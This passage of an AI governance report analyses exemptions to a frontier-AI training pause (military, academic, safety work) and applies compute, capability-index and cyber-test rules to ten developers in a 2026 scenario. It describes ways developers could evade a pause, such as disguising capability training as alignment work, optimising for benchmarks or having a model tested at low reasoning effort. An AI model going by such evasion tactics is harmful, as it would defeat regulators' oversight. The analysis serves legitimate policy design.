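Military contracts are also large enough to pay for a large training run. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. At the rental price and utilisation used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $160 million, so one such contract could cover it. Even if the military paid only for adaptation, the developer could claim that it needed a better general model first. Most of the skills a general model gains in training are useful to both soldiers and civilians, so inspecting the run would not show whether it was for the military.

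The EU's word "exclusively" partly addresses this problem. A pause law could exempt a military project only if its weights, outputs and any methods developed with it stay out of the company's commercial models until the pause ends. The FRONTIER Act would help to enforce such a rule because its emergency orders also apply to modified versions of a named model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal representations. Methods are harder to contain, because engineers who learn a better way to train a model will remember it when they return to the company's other work.

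Under the FRONTIER Act, a company probably could not use a Pentagon contract to override a pause order, since an order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. The Pentagon itself might escape the order, because American courts usually presume that words such as "person" in a statute do not include the federal government. The Commerce Secretary could also let a military project continue by writing an order that exempts particular users or purposes. The Secretary would have to send that order to Congress within three days, so an official would be accountable for the exemption.

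### Universities and public supercomputers

Academic exemptions protect students, independent critics of the companies, and research that no firm would pay for. They could also let through dangerous training if universities and public laboratories have enough computing power. The table gives estimates of how long some of the largest public machines would take to perform 10^26 operations, and to reach the earlier example's lower limit for testing (about 1.6 × 10^25). The estimates assume that one project has the whole machine and gets 35% of its peak speed at the precision normally used for training.

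| Machine | Main processors | Days to 10^26 | Days to 1.6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore, US | About 44,000 | 77 | 12 |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 | 138 | 22 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge, US | About 38,000 | 228 | 36 |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,800 | 308 | 49 |
| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol, UK | About 5,400 | 607 | 97 |

These are lower limits, because hundreds of projects share such machines. A team using a tenth of El Capitan would need more than two years to reach 10^26. All of El Capitan has roughly a fortieth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

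Apertus, one of the most ambitious academic models, supports the same conclusion. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it on Alps and released it in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula given earlier, a sixteenth of New York's threshold. No university is known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations, so the RAISE Act's exemption has had little effect so far.

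An exemption could soon matter for national laboratories. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, the machine could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days. Since a company set up by the University of Chicago manages Argonne, a broad academic exemption might cover the machine too.

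Universities already have enough computing power to modify other people's models. Under the EU guidelines, modifying Kimi K2.5 with a third of its training compute would make the modifier a provider, and using that much compute would take about 12 days on all of Isambard-AI. Improving a single skill, such as cyberattack, should take much less. An academic exemption with no limit on purpose would therefore allow the specialised work that a pause over that skill was meant to stop.

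New York's phrase "to the extent" is a good start, because a university that trains a model for a company should not count as doing academic research. A pause law would also need to end the exemption at the testing limit, or at any level where the model performs close to the triggering model on the dangerous skill. The exemption should not cover publishing the weights either, because academics normally publish what they make, and publishing a dangerous model is the riskiest thing they could do with it.

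### Three precedents for exempting dangerous work

From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or easier to spread among mammals. The National Institutes of Health said it had halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The rules allowed an exemption if the head of the funding agency found the research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

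Nearly half the projects resumed, so officials may have drawn the pause too widely or granted exemptions too easily. Some of the MERS work aimed to adapt the virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments, which is reasonable to allow during an outbreak. But the agency that paid for the research also decided whether it could continue. A Pentagon official ruling on a Pentagon contractor would have the same conflict of interest. The pause also applied only to federally funded research, and the government could only ask privately funded scientists to stop.

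The Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantity limits on permitted uses. A country may make and keep the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX, only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility that inspectors can visit, in vessels of no more than 100 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to be declared.

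Each of these limits is a hundredth of the one above it. An AI version might allow one inspected national facility 10^25 operations during a pause, other licensed laboratories 10^23 each, and anyone 10^21 without a licence. At 35% utilisation, a single H100 would perform 10^21 operations in about a month, and 100 of them would perform 10^23. A limit on chips would be easier to check than one on operations, much as inspectors can measure a vessel more easily than a year's output. The analogy does not extend to a finished model, because stolen weights, unlike sarin, can be copied for any number of attackers. These allowances should therefore cover only training from scratch and never work on the triggering model.

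The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, exempts essential uses. Under a 1992 decision, a use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. The user must also have tried to minimise the amount needed, and existing or recycled stocks must be insufficient. Countries nominate uses, a technical panel assesses them, and the parties decide jointly.

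They have applied the test strictly at times. For 1994 they approved no new production of halons, chemicals that put out fires in aircraft and military vehicles, because stocks were large enough. For 1996 and 1997 they held government rocket programmes to the same test as makers of medicine, and approved ozone-depleting chemicals for asthma inhalers and for making the rocket motors of the US Space Shuttle and Titan rockets.

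The question about existing stocks applies particularly well to military AI. An agency that wanted to train a new model during a pause would have to show that no existing model could do the job, and many agencies could not show this.

### Safety research

Pause schemes usually let safety research continue because a pause can't responsibly end without it. Alaga and Schuett list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the ways to make the model that triggered the pause safer while the pause lasts. But they also tell the developer to stop fine-tuning that model, including with human feedback.

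A pause could stop companies from making their models more capable while allowing alignment work, but officials would have to judge the purpose of each training run. That is difficult because developers use the same method for both. Human feedback can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and can also make it more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A paused company could therefore improve its product considerably while calling the work alignment.

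Testing has a similar problem. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, because the tester tries to bring out the behaviour people fear. A harness that shows how well a model attacks computers also makes it better at attacking them. Research on automated oversight is even harder to classify, since it needs strong models working for long periods, and the same agents could also write better training code.

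An absolute cap on computing for safety work would be a better boundary than a fixed share, which allows more to companies with more chips. A developer with 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation could perform about 5.4 × 10^26 operations in 180 days. If the regulator let it use 10% of that for safety work, it would have 5.4 × 10^25, enough for a model within a factor of ten of the triggering one in the earlier example.

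A regulator would do better to judge safety projects by their results. It could approve a project on condition that independent testers compare the model before and after, on the dangerous skill and on a broad set of ordinary tasks. If the model improved by more than a margin set beforehand, the developer would have to return to the earlier weights. This would catch capability training disguised as safety work, though it would also stop some honest projects that happened to make a model better at everything. Work that doesn't change the weights, such as interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings), needs less supervision. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that interpretability research took too long to be practical during a pause, but a regulator has no good reason to stop people from trying it.

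### Licensing the activity instead of the institution

An institutional exemption is quick to apply, since officials only have to check a name, and it intrudes least on secret work. But it gives companies a reason to move projects to exempt partners. A paused developer could lend its researchers to a university or rent its idle chips to a defence contractor. The exemption would also cover everything the institution did, including work the drafters did not foresee.

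Under a licence, the regulator approves a named project for a stated purpose, with limits on compute, sites and people, and an end date. It can refuse to let weights leave the site. The FRONTIER Act's final orders lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and licences could lapse on the same schedule. The regulator's workload should be manageable, as American officials had only 21 virus projects to consider, and few groups can work on frontier models. Small academic projects below the compute limit would need no licence, so long as they did not work on the dangerous skill.

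The weakest point of the scheme is that the regulator would have to be able to refuse the armed forces, and a civilian agency is unlikely to resist a defence secretary for long. A small panel with security clearances, including members from outside the government, could at least require the Pentagon to explain in writing why an existing model would not meet its needs. If the president overruled the panel, Congress should receive the reasons within days.

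### The case for no exemption

The danger of a model does not depend on who trained it or why. Military models may be the most attractive to foreign spies, and a laboratory that works in secret has fewer outsiders to notice a mistake. If an exempt project passed the threshold while everyone else waited, the pause would have concentrated the dangerous capability in that project without preventing it. Foreign governments would also have little reason to restrain their own programmes if the United States exempted its military. Companies bound by the pause would see exempt developers gain ground and press for exemptions of their own.

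These arguments are convincing against exempting new training runs. They are weaker against exempting tests, containment and repair, because a pause that stopped this work would leave the danger unexamined and might never end safely. A short freeze could reasonably allow the work under licence while barring everyone from training beyond the triggering model's level. The longer the restriction lasts, the harder it will be to hold the armed forces to that limit, particularly if an adversary is known to be continuing.

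## Applying the tests to the developers of late 2026

Suppose a pause law had been in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and the announcement had triggered a six-month pause. The regulator would have had to decide that day which of OpenAI's rivals to pause as well. Four possible rules, applied only to public figures for ten developers, give four different lists. These lists illustrate how the rules work and are not findings about any company. A regulator that could demand records would have had better figures.

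### What was public about ten developers

| Developer | Strongest model on 1 September | Largest published compute estimate, in FLOP | Revenue over $500M | Capabilities Index score | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Yes | 167 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Yes | 162.5 (Fable 5) | No |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Yes | 157.1 | No |
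| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | Yes | 155.2 | No |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | About 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Yes, with its group | 156.2 | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Unknown | 142.5 | Some models |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.2 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | Unknown | 155.2 | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | Unknown | 157.3 | Yes |
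| Xiaomi | MiMo series | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | Unknown | Probably not | 150.2 | Unknown |

Thinking Machines is the heavily funded laboratory with little revenue. It released its first models in July.

The compute estimates in the table come from Epoch AI and mostly describe models from 2025 or earlier. None is for the model in the second column. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, and Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size.

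The index scores are Epoch AI's as of 1 September, except Astra's, which was added later that month because Epoch AI scores a model only once it has at least four benchmark results. Fable 5.1 came out on the day of the trigger and had no score either, so the table gives Fable 5's.

### Who each rule binds

The first rule covers developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The second covers developers within a factor of ten of the largest known training run, and the third covers those within five points of Astra on the Capabilities Index. The fourth, a cyber test, covers developers whose models can do roughly what Astra did. "Unknown" means that the public figures are not enough to decide.

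| Developer | 10^26 and $500M | Factor of ten | Five points | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Anthropic | Bound | Bound | Bound | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Bound | Not bound | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Bound | Not bound | Unknown |
| xAI | Bound | Bound | Not bound | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Not bound | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Not bound | Probably not |
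| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Not bound | Probably not |
| Xiaomi | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | Probably not | Unknown | Not bound | Unknown |

Half of the 40 entries are unknown.

Based on public figures, the compute and revenue rule binds xAI and Anthropic but not OpenAI, whose model set off the pause. Yet OpenAI has almost certainly trained a model above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's chip estimates help here because they count all the chips a developer uses, including rented ones, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 35% utilisation, a tenth of OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 would have performed 10^26 operations in about 20 days. A tenth of Google DeepMind's would have taken 21 days, Anthropic's 28, Meta's 33 and xAI's 55. All five could easily have done such a run, though this is not evidence that they did.

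The revenue half of the rule changes nothing at this compute level, because both developers known to be above 10^26 pass it. It could matter for Thinking Machines, which the rule would leave out even if the company had secretly trained the largest model in the world.

The factor-of-ten rule starts from Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so it covers any developer that has used at least 5 × 10^25. That gives a plausible list of five companies, but the evidence for two of them is poor. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is exactly at the cutoff. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is 4% above it, but that figure is a preliminary estimate Epoch AI made while the model was still in training. If Grok 4 used 5.3 × 10^26 operations, both companies would drop off the list.

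The five-point rule binds only OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length METR measures when the index launched. If that relationship still holds, the rule covers rivals whose models can handle tasks at least about half as long as those Astra can handle.

Anthropic is inside the five-point band by half a point. If the errors in the two scores are independent and Astra's is as large as Fable 5's, the chance that Fable 5 is truly within five points of Astra is about 57%. The same calculation gives about 3% for Moonshot and about 2% for Google. If wrongly leaving out a company does fifty times as much harm as pausing one needlessly, even those chances are around the level that would justify covering a company.

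The cyber test is the only one of the four that measures the danger itself, but it has the least public evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which also tests turning known flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and Sol 30.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, so far below Astra that the test would probably not cover Moonshot. It would probably not cover DeepSeek either, since the V4-Pro that AISI tested in July only matched a closed model from the previous November on short cyber tasks, although DeepSeek updated the model in August.

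Anthropic is the hardest developer to classify. OpenAI had described Sol as competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which suggests that Mythos Preview was about 20 points short of Astra. But Mythos Preview was Anthropic's spring model, and the company had newer ones by September. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two or three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No public result shows an Anthropic model attacking a hardened browser and operating system as Astra did. A regulator would have good reason to test Anthropic's models first, but no basis yet for finding them equivalent to Astra.

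For the other six developers, there appear to be no public results comparable with Astra's.

### Why the rules disagree about xAI and Moonshot

xAI has the largest known training run of the ten developers but only the fifth-highest index score. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements its rivals had made through costly experiments. A compute rule therefore treats xAI as the leader of the field, while a capability rule puts it among the followers.

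The largest published compute estimate for a Moonshot model is a small fraction of Grok 4's, yet Kimi K3 has the third-highest score in the table. Part of the difference arises because that estimate is for K2.5, and K3 probably used far more compute. K3's score may also overstate its capability, since Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. K3's weak ExploitBench result is consistent with this, though Moonshot may simply not have trained for that skill.

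The index could also miss a dangerous model, because it measures broad ability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field. A small model built for attacking computers could score twenty points below Astra and still be the greater concern for a regulator.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves everything else as before.

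| Change | Developers that move in | Developers that move out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26, revenue test kept | OpenAI, Google, Meta, and Mistral if its revenue is high enough | None |
| Band of half an order of magnitude instead of one | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Band of one and a half orders | Mistral | None |
| Largest run assumed to be 2 × 10^27 | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
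| Three index points instead of five | None | Anthropic |
| Thirteen index points instead of five | Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot | None |
| Five index points, with the trigger on 1 March 2026 | Google, xAI | None |
| Five points on a coding index | Meta | None |

The fourth row assumes that some developer has done a run as large as past growth would predict. The factor-of-ten cutoff then rises to 2 × 10^26 and, on the published estimates, only xAI is above it. Learning about one company's large secret run would therefore release four others from the pause, including OpenAI, although their models had not changed. Setting the cutoff relative to the triggering model, Astra, would instead require knowing its compute, which OpenAI has not published.

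The index margin is most sensitive between nine and thirteen points, where the number of covered developers goes from two to seven. Moonshot, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta are within 2.2 points of one another and their 90% intervals all overlap, so any cutoff within that group would separate companies whose scores do not reliably differ. Alibaba, which is not among the ten, is in the same group, with a score of 156.4 for Qwen 3.8 Max. A regulator using the index should therefore put its cutoff in the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot or the gap below Meta, where the next of the ten is five points lower. Epoch AI also refits all its scores together whenever new results arrive, so a company could cross a cutoff without anyone retesting its model.

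If the trigger had come six months earlier, on 1 March, the reference model would have been OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which led with a score of 156.2. The best models from Anthropic, Google and xAI were all within five points of it. By September Google's best score had risen by 2.5 points and xAI's by 4.1, but the leading score had risen by almost 11, so both companies left the list even though their models had improved. Moonshot's position changed even faster. Its best model scored 151.0 until it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, which closed more than six points of its gap to Astra. A list drawn up in early July would have understated how close Moonshot was.

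Astra had no index score on 1 September, so a regulator acting that day would have had to use Fable 5, the highest-scoring model available, as the reference. The regulator would still have bound only OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kimi K3 would have fallen below the cutoff by only 0.15 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash by 0.36, and both margins are well within the error of either score.

The choice of index also affects which companies are bound. On its general index in early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On that index, Anthropic's place on the list would no longer depend on half a point. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks* reports that Astra scored 67 on the same company's index for coding agents, roughly equal to Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A five-point rule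 on the coding index would bind Meta, which is 12 points behind Astra on Epoch AI's index. Muse Spark 1.3 is newer than the Meta model in the table, so some of the change may come from the model rather than the index. For a threshold about attacking software, a coding index may well be more relevant than a general one.

The reasoning effort setting matters as much as the choice of index. Artificial Analysis now lists Astra at 57 on its general index at maximum reasoning effort and 43 at low effort. A developer could get well outside a five-point band by having its model tested at a lower setting, so the rule has to specify the highest setting.

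### What the regulator could have done on the day

Under the two-stage approach suggested earlier, the regulator would have ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to stop large training runs for the few weeks that testing takes. It would have tested Anthropic first, because the evidence about its models' cyber skill is strongest. Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Thinking Machines could have kept working while they reported their training runs and submitted their models. Of these five, the published estimates would have put only Mistral in the wider testing band. The regulator would have needed the index to bring in Moonshot and DeepSeek, and its own inquiries to find Xiaomi and Thinking Machines.

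An American regulator could not have enforced any of this directly against Mistral in France or against Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China.

Twelve of the twenty unknown entries are in the two compute columns. A law requiring every developer to report its training compute and revenue before the trigger would have filled them in, with some added paperwork. Seven more are in the cyber column, and testers would have needed several weeks with each company's strongest model to fill those in.
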